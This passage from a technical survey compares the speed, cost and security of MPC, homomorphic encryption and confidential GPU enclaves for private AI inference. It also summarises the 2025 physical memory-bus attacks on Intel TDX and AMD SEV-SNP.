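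*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) compares binary shares with function secret sharing on a model that needs about 435,000 comparisons per prediction. Binary shares required 1,727 rounds and 481 MB of traffic from each server. Function secret sharing cut this to 90 rounds and 41.5 MB. With a delay of 70 milliseconds per round, the rounds alone would take about two minutes with binary shares and six seconds with function secret sharing. The developers then stopped hiding the protein and the weights and redesigned the model accordingly, which cut the totals to 37 rounds and 0.5 MB. Traffic fell about 950-fold overall, but function secret sharing accounted for only a factor of 12, and the rest came from protecting less and changing the model.

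### Both kinds of MPC against homomorphic encryption

Huang and colleagues tested both methods and homomorphic encryption on the same hardware, with one Nvidia A6000 GPU per machine. They used an optimised version of the CrypTen library for binary conversion, Orca (on image classifiers) and Sigma (on language models) for function secret sharing, and Cheddar and NEXUS for homomorphic encryption. The image classifiers were ResNet-20 (0.27 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (25.6 million). The language models were BERT-Tiny (4.4 million) and the much larger BERT-Base.

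The researchers ran both MPC parties on one machine and measured the computation, the number of rounds and the size of the messages. They then calculated how long the messages would take on five different networks. For homomorphic encryption, some layers of BERT-Base and ResNet-50 did not fit in the GPU's memory, so the researchers timed smaller layers and scaled up the results.

The table shows their figures for BERT-Base. Each cell gives the time for a single request, then the number of requests per hour in batches of 128.

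| Network (round-trip delay, bandwidth) | Binary conversion | Function secret sharing | Function secret sharing, online phase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast local (0.02 ms, 50 GB/s) | 5.3 s; 1,600 | 5.9 s; 650 | 1.3 s; 3,300 |
| Slower local (0.02 ms, 1 GB/s) | 9.1 s; 610 | 24 s; 140 | 2.3 s; 1,800 |
| Fast long-distance (70 ms, 50 GB/s) | 183 s; 1,000 | 38 s; 610 | 33 s; 2,700 |
| Medium long-distance (70 ms, 1 GB/s) | 187 s; 500 | 55 s; 150 | 34 s; 1,600 |
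| Slow long-distance (70 ms, 70 MB/s) | 243 s; 60 | 301 s; 11 | 47 s; 250 |

Homomorphic encryption took an estimated 149 seconds on every network and could process about 24 requests per hour.

For a single request, binary conversion is slow mainly because of network delay. At 1 GB/s, moving from a local to a long-distance link raises the time from 9.1 to 187 seconds, which implies about 2,500 rounds of messages. Fifty times more bandwidth on the long-distance link saves only four seconds. Function secret sharing needs only about 450 rounds, but it depends heavily on bandwidth because it has to deliver keys. On the slow link, the offline phase takes 254 of the 301 seconds.

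Batching removes most of the slowdown caused by distance. At 1 GB/s, binary conversion completes 610 requests per hour on the local network and 500 on the long-distance one.

The ranking also depends on the size of the model. Over the medium long-distance link, homomorphic encryption was the fastest method for the two smallest models. It classified an image with ResNet-20 in 1.7 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for function secret sharing and 14 seconds for binary conversion. But its time rose 37-fold from BERT-Tiny to BERT-Base, compared with 9-fold for function secret sharing and 6-fold for binary conversion.

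Huang and colleagues do not time the models without protection. Jayashankar and colleagues report a time of 0.005 seconds for plain BERT-Base. Compared with that, a single request with binary conversion would be about 1,000 times slower on the fast local network and 37,000 times slower on the medium long-distance one. The slowdown on equal hardware would be smaller, because Jayashankar and colleagues used a B200, which is much faster than an A6000.

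### Money and energy

The study compares costs only in relative terms, but its prices and timings are enough to estimate rough dollar costs. The researchers assumed $0.001 per second for a machine with one GPU. For the fastest links, they also included $0.02 per gigabyte sent and $0.0236 per second for the network port.

| Method, BERT-Base on the fast long-distance link | Computing | Data transfer | Port | Total per request |
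|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | 15 cents | almost none | none needed | about 15 cents |
| Binary conversion | 1 cent | 8 cents | 8 cents | about 17 cents |
| Function secret sharing | 1 cent | 38 cents | 14 cents | about 53 cents |

The data-transfer figures are based on estimates of about 4 GB per request for binary conversion, inferred from how its running time changes with bandwidth, and 19 GB for function secret sharing, 18 GB of which are keys, from Ma and colleagues' measurements of Sigma. The totals could easily be off by a factor of two, but they fit Huang and colleagues' finding that data transfer drives the cost of MPC. A faster connection can cost more because of the port charge. Function secret sharing is the most expensive method, although its online phase is the fastest.

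Binary conversion always used the least energy, although with the small models it wasted up to nearly half of that energy on processors waiting for messages. Homomorphic encryption used about 10 watt-hours per request because it kept a GPU working at about 250 watts for the whole 149 seconds. Function secret sharing used even more on the slow link. These figures exclude the network's energy use, because the provider does not pay for it directly. At the study's estimate of 850 joules per gigabyte, sending 18 GB of keys would add about 4 watt-hours.

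### Offline costs do not go away

Huang and colleagues also simulated a busy service that uses function secret sharing. They sent 200 batches of images to ResNet-20 over the slow link, one every ten seconds on average. The batches required 3.8 TB of keys in total. When the servers had too little room to stockpile keys, waiting times rose above 300 seconds.

Storing the keys on disk also causes delays. With disks that read 1 GB per second, BERT-Base's throughput on the medium long-distance link fell to 12% of its online figure. Disks ten times as fast almost eliminated the slowdown. Fast storage and a large enough stockpile of keys can therefore prevent delays, but the provider still pays to produce and send new keys for every request.

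### Faster hardware favours homomorphic encryption

Processors have improved much faster than long-distance networks, whose delay has a physical minimum set by the speed of light. Huang and colleagues therefore expect homomorphic encryption to become more competitive. They modelled a future in which computing improves up to 100 times more than networks do. Homomorphic encryption was still slower online than function secret sharing, but function secret sharing quickly became the slowest method when they included the time needed to deliver keys.

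The shift already seems to be under way. TurboFHE, by You and colleagues, processes a BERT-Base input in 17.8 seconds on an RTX 5090, about eight times faster than the estimate for NEXUS on an A6000. A newer GPU would hardly speed up binary conversion over a long distance, because about 178 of its 187 seconds are spent waiting. If the inputs are equally long, homomorphic encryption is now the fastest option for a single request at that distance, faster even than function secret sharing, whose online phase takes 34 seconds. MPC has kept more of its lead in bulk work. TurboFHE completes about 200 requests per hour, while binary conversion completes about 500 on the medium link. Terrazzo, by Shokri and Tsoutsos, also reaches about 500, but only when 256 inputs share one key.

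### Language models with billions of parameters

*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that most tests of encrypted inference stop at models the size of BERT. Das and colleagues found that the largest conventional model anyone had run with full protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. Demonstrations with larger models used only part of the model for each token or encrypted only part of the computation.

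The best recent result for a model of this kind comes from Ma and colleagues, who improved on Sigma. Their compiler turns GELU, the exponential and similar functions into the same two steps: a batch of comparisons, and a lookup that fetches the formula for the relevant part of the curve. This cut the time for softmax in BERT-Base from 356 to 160 milliseconds. They also ran Llama-3.1-8B with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU per party. One pass through the model produces one token:

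| Prompt length | Online time per pass | Keys per pass | Time to make the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 6.2 s | 83 GB | 4.3 s |
| 32 tokens | 7.7 s | 109 GB | 5.1 s |
| 64 tokens | 10.6 s | 160 GB | 6.6 s |

The online time is several hundred times longer than an unprotected pass, a small slowdown for encrypted computation. But the times don't include delivering the keys. At 1 GB per second, the 160 GB of keys would take 160 seconds to arrive, and at $0.02 per gigabyte, delivery would cost $3.20 for a single token. TurboFHE processes a prompt twice as long in 85 seconds on one GPU of the same type. So for an 8-billion-parameter model, MPC is faster than homomorphic encryption only if the keys have already arrived.

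Shorter prompts would not solve this, because each pass needs about 57 GB of keys regardless of prompt length, plus 1.6 GB for each token. A system that processed only one new token at a time would still need almost 60 GB of keys for each token, unless its designers found a way to shrink the fixed part. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project 1.4 TB of keys per pass. Delivering them over a local network at 9.4 gigabits per second would take about 20 minutes, while the online phase would take less than two minutes.

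Other designs combine MPC with homomorphic encryption. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses CKKS for the matrix products and MPC for the other functions, so it needs neither bootstrapping nor long polynomials. It also replaces the transformer with a Mamba-2 model, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. A 12-layer model processed a 2,048-token document in 77 minutes on one A100 and in 36 minutes on four. Those times may be acceptable for a contract or a medical file, but the model is far smaller than the ones people use as chatbots.

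### Finding operators who do not collude

In Zhu and colleagues' system, the two parties are the user and the provider. Collusion isn't a concern because the user has no reason to help the provider read the user's own data. But the user's device has to stay connected and take part in every round, usually over a long-distance link.

Alternatively, the user can send shares to two or more servers and wait for the answer. *SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) spreads the computation over several service providers in this way, so a break-in at one of them does not expose the data. The providers' promise not to collude is most credible when they are separate companies with separate premises.

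That independence conflicts with speed, because delays are shortest between servers in the same building, and those servers usually belong to one operator. When one operator runs all the servers, secret sharing protects only against an intruder who reaches one of them. The fastest published times therefore tend to come from the setting with the weakest guarantee. Operators in neighbouring cities would be a compromise. For BERT-Base, Ma and colleagues project 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds on a link with a 4-millisecond delay and less bandwidth.

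Function secret sharing requires trust in another party, the dealer. The dealer knows every mask, so a dealer who sees either server's messages can recover the hidden numbers. Ma and colleagues assume a dealer but do not say who it would be. They also treat the model's weights as public by default, which would be unacceptable to a developer that sells access to a secret model and does not want a second operator to see it. Most designs can hide the weights too, but this adds overhead.

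Users can't set this up on their own because, as *From Models to Services* points out, the provider has to run the protocol. In the two-server version, the provider also has to find a second company that customers will believe is independent and that will supply GPUs for every request. Faster protocols would make this cheaper, but the provider would still need the second company.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) needs no partner when the weights are public. A trusted machine adds a random mask to each vector and sends it to an untrusted GPU, which multiplies it by the weights at normal speed. The trusted machine then removes the mask's contribution from the result and computes softmax and the other difficult functions itself, without encryption. With Qwen2.5-72B, the trusted side spent only 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the preparation of the masks. Each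 matrix product requires a round trip, so the two machines must be very close together. Merbaum and colleagues suggest using a GPU inside an enclave as the trusted machine, in the same data centre as the untrusted ones. The user would then have to trust the maker of the enclave's hardware, but would no longer depend on two operators staying independent.

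## Enclaves: how they work and what they cost

An enclave avoids the main overhead of homomorphic encryption and MPC because the chips inside it compute on unencrypted numbers. Encryption applies mainly to data that leaves a chip, so most of the slowdown comes from communication between chips. The slowdown ranges from about 1% to more than 100%, and much of that variation comes from the serving software.

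### From start-up to an encrypted reply

A hosted language model usually runs in a virtual machine with one or more GPUs attached. A confidential virtual machine looks much the same to the software inside it, but the processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host operating system and the hypervisor never have. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's Hopper (H100 and H200) and Blackwell (B200 and B300) GPU generations have a matching confidential mode.

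Attestation comes first, and *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the firmware, and the firmware measures the operating system. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs these measurements. The virtual machine also sends the GPU a fresh random number, and the GPU signs a report that contains it, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The GPU's signature traces back to a secret key that Nvidia built into the chip. A verification service checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with the expected values. If they match, it releases the secrets the software needs, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights.

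On a server with TDX and an H200, attestation took 1.16 seconds on average, with the verification service on the same machine. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, from July 2026, notes that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no overhead to individual requests. Users who want to check the enclave themselves also need an attestation, but they can reuse the result. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source serving system, this reuse brings the average overhead down to a few milliseconds per request.

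Attestation covers only what the system measures. Many cloud customers manage their virtual machines with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read the data there. Their system therefore measures the application too, and gives the keys only to the application. The extra check took 15 milliseconds. Software with a correct measurement can still have flaws, and Nvidia states that its confidential containers do not cover application vulnerabilities.

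Once the enclave is running, the user's computer encrypts a prompt with a key agreed with the software inside. The host passes on the ciphertext but cannot read it. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt and splits it into tokens. A circuit encrypts this data as it moves from the processor to the memory chips. Data in the processor's caches stays unencrypted, so software runs as usual (Intel, 2026).

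The GPU normally fetches data directly from main memory, but it cannot read the enclave's encrypted part. The processor therefore encrypts a copy of the data and places it in an ordinary shared area called the bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the copy, decrypts it and runs the model on the unencrypted data. Each new token returns by the same route, and the virtual machine encrypts the answer for the user.

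Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues expected Blackwell to encrypt it, and Asad and Grunseid describe it as encrypted. Yin and Wang (2026) write in *The Serialized Bridge* that a firewall blocks outside access but the data is unencrypted. Verma and Drean (2026) agree in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* Yin and Wang also found almost no slowdown in work that stays on the Blackwell GPU, which is consistent with unencrypted memory.

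### Why communication costs more than arithmetic

Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, compared a B300 GPU with protection on and off. It multiplied matrices at 1,570 trillion operations per second with protection and 1,574 trillion without. A chain of 96,000 matrix products took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. But copying data from main memory to the GPU slowed from 55 to 11 GB per second.

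While a model writes an answer, the number of crossings between the processor and the GPU matters more than the slower copying, which adds little delay because only a few kilobytes cross per token. To produce each token, the processor launches a long series of small GPU programs called kernels, each of which does one operation such as a matrix product. In an enclave, every launch command travels over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch on an unprotected B200 and 15.7 on a protected one.

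They then wrote a test program that imitates one step of a transformer with 36 layers. Each layer has five matrix products and the output needs one more, which makes 181 launches. The expected extra time is at least

181 × 12 µs ≈ 2,170 µs,

or about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time rose from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. That is 3.7 milliseconds more, or about 20 microseconds per launch, so 12 microseconds is a floor. The slowdown was 2.4.

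Nvidia's software can also record a series of launches as a graph, which the processor then starts with a single command. When one graph contained the whole step, the step's time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds, or about 4%. The GPU did the same arithmetic in both tests.

Real serving software falls between these extremes. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, splits its graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 launches per step. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-parameter model with eight requests at once, each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, an overhead of about 50%. The 2.28-millisecond difference is close to what 185 launches should add. A larger batch makes the step longer but adds no launches, so they expect the overhead to fall towards 15%.

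### Waiting for each token

Enclaves also disrupt the way serving software hides delays. After each step, the GPU sends the token it has produced to the CPU. Normally, the CPU prepares the next step during this transfer. In an enclave, the CPU has to wait until the token has passed through the bounce buffer, and the GPU runs out of work in the meantime.

Asad and Grunseid saw this with Qwen3-8B on SGLang, another popular engine. With 64 requests in progress, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Power draw fell proportionally less, from 687 to 543 watts, so these figures imply about 29% more energy per token, although Asad and Grunseid conclude from the lower power draw that protection does not increase energy use.

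The remedy is to let a separate thread wait for the copy while the main thread prepares the next step. On a single GPU, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as on the unprotected machine. With this and other patches, a server running a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% of its throughput in most tests, and 6.5% in the worst.

Yin and Wang found a similar problem in vLLM on a B300. By default, vLLM prepares each step while the previous one is finishing, which saves about 3 milliseconds per step on an unprotected machine but adds about 4 in an enclave. Turning this feature off raised protected throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The remaining overhead is 10%, because an operator without an enclave would leave the feature on and get 4,522. Comparing the two machines with the feature off gives an overhead of only 1%, since the unprotected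 machine then reaches 4,153. A 30-line patch lowered the overhead somewhat further, to 9% with 512 requests in progress, but Yin and Wang lost access to the machine before they could repeat the test.

Asad and Grunseid attribute vLLM's losses to kernel launches, while Yin and Wang rule out launches and trace 1.54 of 1.56 lost seconds to 1,138 small copies. They tested different models and batch sizes, so both may be right about their own tests. In either case, the software can reduce the loss by crossing between processor and GPU less often, or by not making the GPU wait.

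### Results on Blackwell GPUs

Asad and Grunseid ran their paired tests, with and without protection, on a server with eight B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential inference.

Their figure of 1–3% for well-configured inference comes from MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token (6 billion of 229 billion). They used a patched version of SGLang and sent 32 requests at a time, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. Throughput fell by 1.5% on four GPUs, and on eight it fell by 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another. With stock software on a single GPU, it fell by 30–40%, and Qwen3-8B slowed by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6.

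The overhead is smaller when answers are long. In single runs on eight GPUs, throughput fell by 14.4% with 256-token answers, 7.0% with 1,024 tokens and 1.1% with 2,048. While the model processes a prompt, the GPUs exchange large amounts of data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, and Blackwell encrypts that data. Generating the answer involves much less data per step, so the slowdown from processing the prompt is a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. A service that summarises documents in a few sentences would probably lose more throughput than one that writes long reports.

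The loss also depends on how the model is divided among GPUs. One method splits every layer, so the GPUs must combine their results after each layer. When MiniMax-M2.7's attention layers were split between pairs of GPUs, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. For a larger Qwen model, with attention layers kept whole and experts spread across the GPUs, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts grew longer.

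In Nvidia's own test of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B300 server, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of requests and the prompt length. Nvidia advertises "up to" 98% of normal performance, which is near the better end of that range.

Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells access to models and runs all of them inside enclaves. On Blackwell GPUs, they found that enclave protection added about 1% to the time between tokens with an inference engine that Nvidia had adapted for enclaves. With unadapted vLLM, it added about 30% under heavy load and more than 100% under light load. In their worst case, Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s took 118% longer per token when it served one short request at a time.

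All three groups that report the lowest overhead on Blackwell chips sell chips or services that benefit from low figures. They also publish their unfavourable results and name the software behind each figure, so others can check their claims. The low figures are best read as what an operator can achieve with adapted software and a suitable workload. An operator who simply switches protection on should expect higher overhead.

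### Independent results on the H100 and H200

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested a rented H100 with Llama2-7B and unmodified vLLM, and found that the overhead fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and prompts grew. On the same type of GPU, Wang and colleagues at Mozilla and its subsidiary Anonym found overheads of 11.5% to 21.1%. They advise operators of similar systems to reserve 15–25% more capacity as a starting point. On an H200 with Llama-3.1-8B, Schambach and colleagues found that protection added 74% to the time between tokens for single requests and 35% for batches of 64.

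Batch size and prompt length explain part of this spread. Schambach and colleagues used prompts and answers of only 128 tokens in that test, so the fixed overhead was large relative to the GPU's work. When they lengthened the prompt from 32 to 1,024 tokens, the overhead on the first token fell from 38% to 11%. The rate of requests also matters. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, requests arrived slowly enough to leave the machine idle much of the time, and protection reduced throughput by only 1.1%.

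Software probably explains more. Schambach and colleagues ran an early 2025 version of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's engine. Verma and Drean got their 1% with a much later version that includes changes for enclaves. Scheduling could also account for the gap between the two H100 studies. Yin and Wang's measurements on an H200 imply an overhead of 12.6% with vLLM's default scheduling and 1.3% with the simpler kind. Wang and colleagues do not name their engine and did not profile the causes, so this is a guess.

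The amount of computation per step is a better guide to the overhead than the total number of parameters. Verma and Drean report that on one H200, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 8% of its throughput and a 70-billion-parameter model only 1%. Wang and colleagues found a larger loss with the bigger of their two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, than with Mistral-7B. But the Qwen model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it may need less computation per step than Mistral does. On a B300, Yin and Wang also found larger losses with mixture-of-experts models (25–28%) than with conventional ones (13–14%).

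| Source | GPUs | Model and load | Software | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, long answers | Patched SGLang | 1.02–1.04 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests | Stock SGLang | 1.5–1.6 |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests | Patched SGLang | 1.01–1.08 |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests | vLLM, default / adjusted for the enclave | 1.27 / 1.10 |
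| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6, 1–32 requests | Stock vLLM | 1.5–2.2 (time between tokens) |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama2-7B, various batches and prompts | Stock vLLM | 1.04–1.08 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, various loads | Unspecified | 1.12–1.21 |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, 1–64 requests, short texts | Early-2025 TensorRT-LLM | 1.4–1.7 (time between tokens) |

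Faster GPUs increase the relative overhead because they shorten the computation but not the data transfers between the enclave and the GPU. With the same software and workload, Yin and Wang measured a performance loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. A newer hardware standard, TDISP, would let a GPU exchange data directly with the enclave's memory, without the bounce buffer, but the systems in these studies did not yet support it.

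### Enclaves without a GPU

Small models can also run in an enclave on an ordinary processor. Much of the overhead then comes from memory encryption, because the processor has to fetch the weights from encrypted main memory. Chrapek and colleagues' figure of at most 10.7% for a protected virtual machine came from a single Intel processor. On two processors, the overhead rose to 12–24% with TDX and up to 230% with SGX, Intel's older technology, because the link between the processors encrypts its traffic and the enclave software placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

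CPUs are slower than GPUs but cheaper to rent. At the cloud prices Chrapek and colleagues used, a million tokens from a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much as from a CPU enclave when requests came one at a time. At a batch size of 128 the costs were equal, and longer prompts also reduced the CPU's cost advantage. A CPU is therefore a reasonable choice for a small model with few users. Llama2-70B was too slow even on two CPUs. Each token took more than 200 milliseconds, which is about how long a person takes to read one.

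### Training, loading and several machines

Enclaves slow training more than inference because the GPUs have to combine their results at every training step. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 13% for a conventional model with 41 billion parameters and 11% for a mixture-of-experts model. The conventional model's overhead rose to 24% with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because the arithmetic took less time and communication took up a larger share of each step.

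Verma and Drean measured larger slowdowns when they fine-tuned existing models on eight GPUs. Throughput fell by 18–21% when they trained all the weights, which is an overhead of 22–27%. It fell by 30–32% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA needs less arithmetic per step but almost as much coordination.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but Verma and Drean's measurements cast doubt on that explanation. Protection added 9 to 13 microseconds to each small exchange on Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt NVLink traffic, and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. Verma and Drean suspect that a set-up step in Nvidia's firmware causes the delay. If so, faster encryption would not help much, and only Nvidia could fix the problem.

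Loading a model can also take much longer. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's standard method took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model into a protected B300. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by setting up several channels in advance and copying over them at once. Slow loading would delay an operator that starts extra machines when demand rises, but measures of tokens per second don't include it.

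All the GPU results above come from single servers, so a developer whose model spans several servers cannot assume a slowdown of a few per cent. Nvidia's GPUs normally exchange data with other servers directly through the network card, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through both servers' CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential machines, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones. Asad and Grunseid expect particular difficulty for services that read prompts on one group of machines and write answers on another, but did not measure it.

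Attestation also has a gap on B300 servers, where several customers can each rent a group of GPUs that share the same NVLink switches. Yin and Wang found that a customer can verify the virtual machine and the GPUs but not the host software that sets the routes between GPUs, so the customer has to trust the operator with the routing.

### What memory encryption gave up for speed

Memory protection can guarantee confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (the processor detects if someone changes it) and freshness (the processor detects if someone restores an older value). Intel's early SGX enclaves offered all three, but programs had to work within 128 MB of protected memory, as PC Gamer's *Intel is finally improving its CPU security* describes.

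Guaranteeing freshness adds the most overhead. The processor has to keep a counter for each block of memory and protect the counters too, usually with further layers of checks, so a single read can require several more. This was workable for 128 MB of protected memory, but a virtual machine that serves a language model may need hundreds of gigabytes. Chip makers therefore chose a simpler kind of encryption for large enclaves. Wilke, in a dissertation at the University of Lübeck, describes a trend towards "deterministic memory encryption without integrity or freshness" and shows that this kind of encryption can leak information.

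Deterministic encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same value at the same address under the same key. The processor needs no counters or extra reads. But anyone who can observe the encrypted memory can tell when a value changes and when an earlier one returns. If a location only holds "yes" or "no", the observer sees two ciphertexts and may work out which is which.

Intel offers two levels of protection for TDX. The basic one, "logical integrity", marks each block of memory as belonging to an enclave or not, which stops other software from reading it. "Cryptographic integrity" adds a 28-bit code for detecting whether someone has altered the block. Intel stores the code in space normally reserved for correcting memory errors, so it uses no extra bandwidth, but memory is less reliable because less space remains for error correction. The code depends on the data, its address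 and the key but not on a counter, so an old block restored with its old code would still pass the check.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that this choice has practical consequences. They extracted secret keys from servers with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP by observing the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000. TEE.fail works on current servers, whereas WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published a few weeks earlier, worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

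The attacker needs physical access to the server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A remote criminal would rarely have both, and The Hacker News reported no known use outside the laboratory at the time. But the company that operates the server has both, and enclaves are meant to protect users from that company.

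Some of the extracted keys were used to sign attestations. An operator with such a key can produce a valid attestation for an enclave that does not exist. SecurityWeek reports that this extends to Nvidia's GPUs, so an operator could run a model without any protection while the user's check still succeeds, and the user could not detect this remotely.

The chip makers did not dispute the result. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that Intel cannot fix the encryption circuit by updating the processor's built-in code. Intel's integrity codes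 would not help either, because the attack reads memory traffic without changing it.

Some system designers promise more protection than the chips' makers do. Schambach and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can probe the server's memory, but they build their defence on TDX and SEV-SNP, whose makers don't claim to protect against such attacks. A provider can reduce the risk with locked racks, cameras and rules about who may touch the machines, but users then have to trust the people who enforce those measures. Users would need less of that trust if the chip's memory encryption also guaranteed freshness. Such a chip would probably be slower, but none of the benchmarks shows by how much, because they all measure enclaves without that guarantee.

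## How the slowdowns have changed since 2009

Craig Gentry described the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme in 2009. Homomorphic encryption has since become many orders of magnitude faster, mostly through better mathematics and, later, GPUs. MPC has also improved steadily. The slowdown for enclaves fell mainly in one step, when Nvidia built memory isolation into a GPU.

### Homomorphic encryption from the first scheme to BERT

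Gentry's central idea was bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext by running the decryption procedure under encryption. In *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* (2011), Gentry and Halevi timed this step on a single processor. Refreshing one encrypted bit took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the settings, and the public key was as large as 2.3 GB.

Zama, a company that develops homomorphic encryption software, also gives 30 minutes as the early estimate. The first version of its software refreshed a 4-bit number in 53 milliseconds on a CPU, and a later version takes less than a millisecond on a GPU. CKKS refreshes many numbers together. Jayashankar and colleagues measured a time of 14.5 milliseconds, which works out to less than half a microsecond per number if the ciphertext holds its full 32,768 numbers. These timings cover different kinds of data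 at different security levels, so they don't give a meaningful yearly rate of improvement.

The first well-known encrypted neural network was CryptoNets, which Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in 2016. It recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. A run took about 250 seconds on one PC, whether it processed one image or 4,096. The network was shallow enough to run without bootstrapping, and it used squaring in place of the usual activation function.

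In 2021, Lee, Kang and colleagues ran ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, with bootstrapping. Classifying one small photo took about three hours on a large server. With tighter data packing, a 2022 follow-up took about 38 minutes on a single processor thread.

The next systems ran transformers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues presented NEXUS in February 2025, in *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive*. They describe it as the first system to run a transformer with only one exchange of messages between user and server. *THOR*, which runs the same model on one GPU, followed later that year.

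| Published | System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Gentry and Halevi | Refresh one bit | 1 CPU | 30 s to 30 min |
| 2016 | CryptoNets | Classify up to 4,096 digits | 1 PC | 250 s |
| 2021 | Lee, Kang and colleagues | ResNet-20, one photo | Server CPU | About 3 hours |
| 2022 | Follow-up to the 2021 system | ResNet-20, one photo | 1 CPU thread | About 38 min |
| 2025 | NEXUS | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 32 CPU threads | 857 s per input, averaged over a batch |
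| 2025 | NEXUS | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 4 A100s | 37.3 s per input, averaged over a batch |
| 2025 | NEXUS | Llama-3-8B, 8 tokens | 4 A100s | 51.8 s per input, averaged over a batch |
| 2025 | NEXUS, as reported in *THOR* | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 1 A100 | 2.7 hours |
| 2025 | THOR | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 1 A100 | 10 min |

The table gives very different times for NEXUS because the 37.3 seconds is an average over a batch, and no user would get an answer that quickly. NEXUS ran on four GPUs, so that average amounts to 149 GPU-seconds per input, compared with about 600 for THOR. THOR returns a single answer 16 times faster, but NEXUS would use about a quarter of the GPU time per input if a provider could fill its batches.

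Huang and colleagues estimated that a single NEXUS request on one A6000 would also take 149 seconds, which is much closer to the batch average than to 2.7 hours. They scaled this estimate up from smaller layers, so it may be too low. If so, homomorphic encryption was slower relative to MPC for single requests than their comparison suggests, at least until the faster systems of 2026.

The same problem affects *LEAF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sped up the feedforward block, one part of each transformer layer. NEXUS took 5,378 seconds for that block and LEAF took 53.4 in the same environment, making the wait about a hundred times shorter. But NEXUS can process 32 inputs in that time, an average of 168 seconds each. If LEAF handled one input at a time, a provider with full batches would process inputs only about three times faster by using it.

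### Algorithms, GPUs and altered models

In one step of NEXUS, the algorithm contributed more to the speedup than the hardware did. At the end of a run, the server finds the highest-scoring word in the vocabulary, which for BERT has 30,522 entries. An older method, Phoenix, needs about one encrypted comparison per entry. NEXUS compares many pairs of entries at once and keeps the winners, so it needs only about 16 rounds of comparison. On a CPU, this cut the time from 3,004 seconds to 54, a factor of 56. Moving the step to four GPUs then cut it to 2.5 seconds, a further factor of 22.

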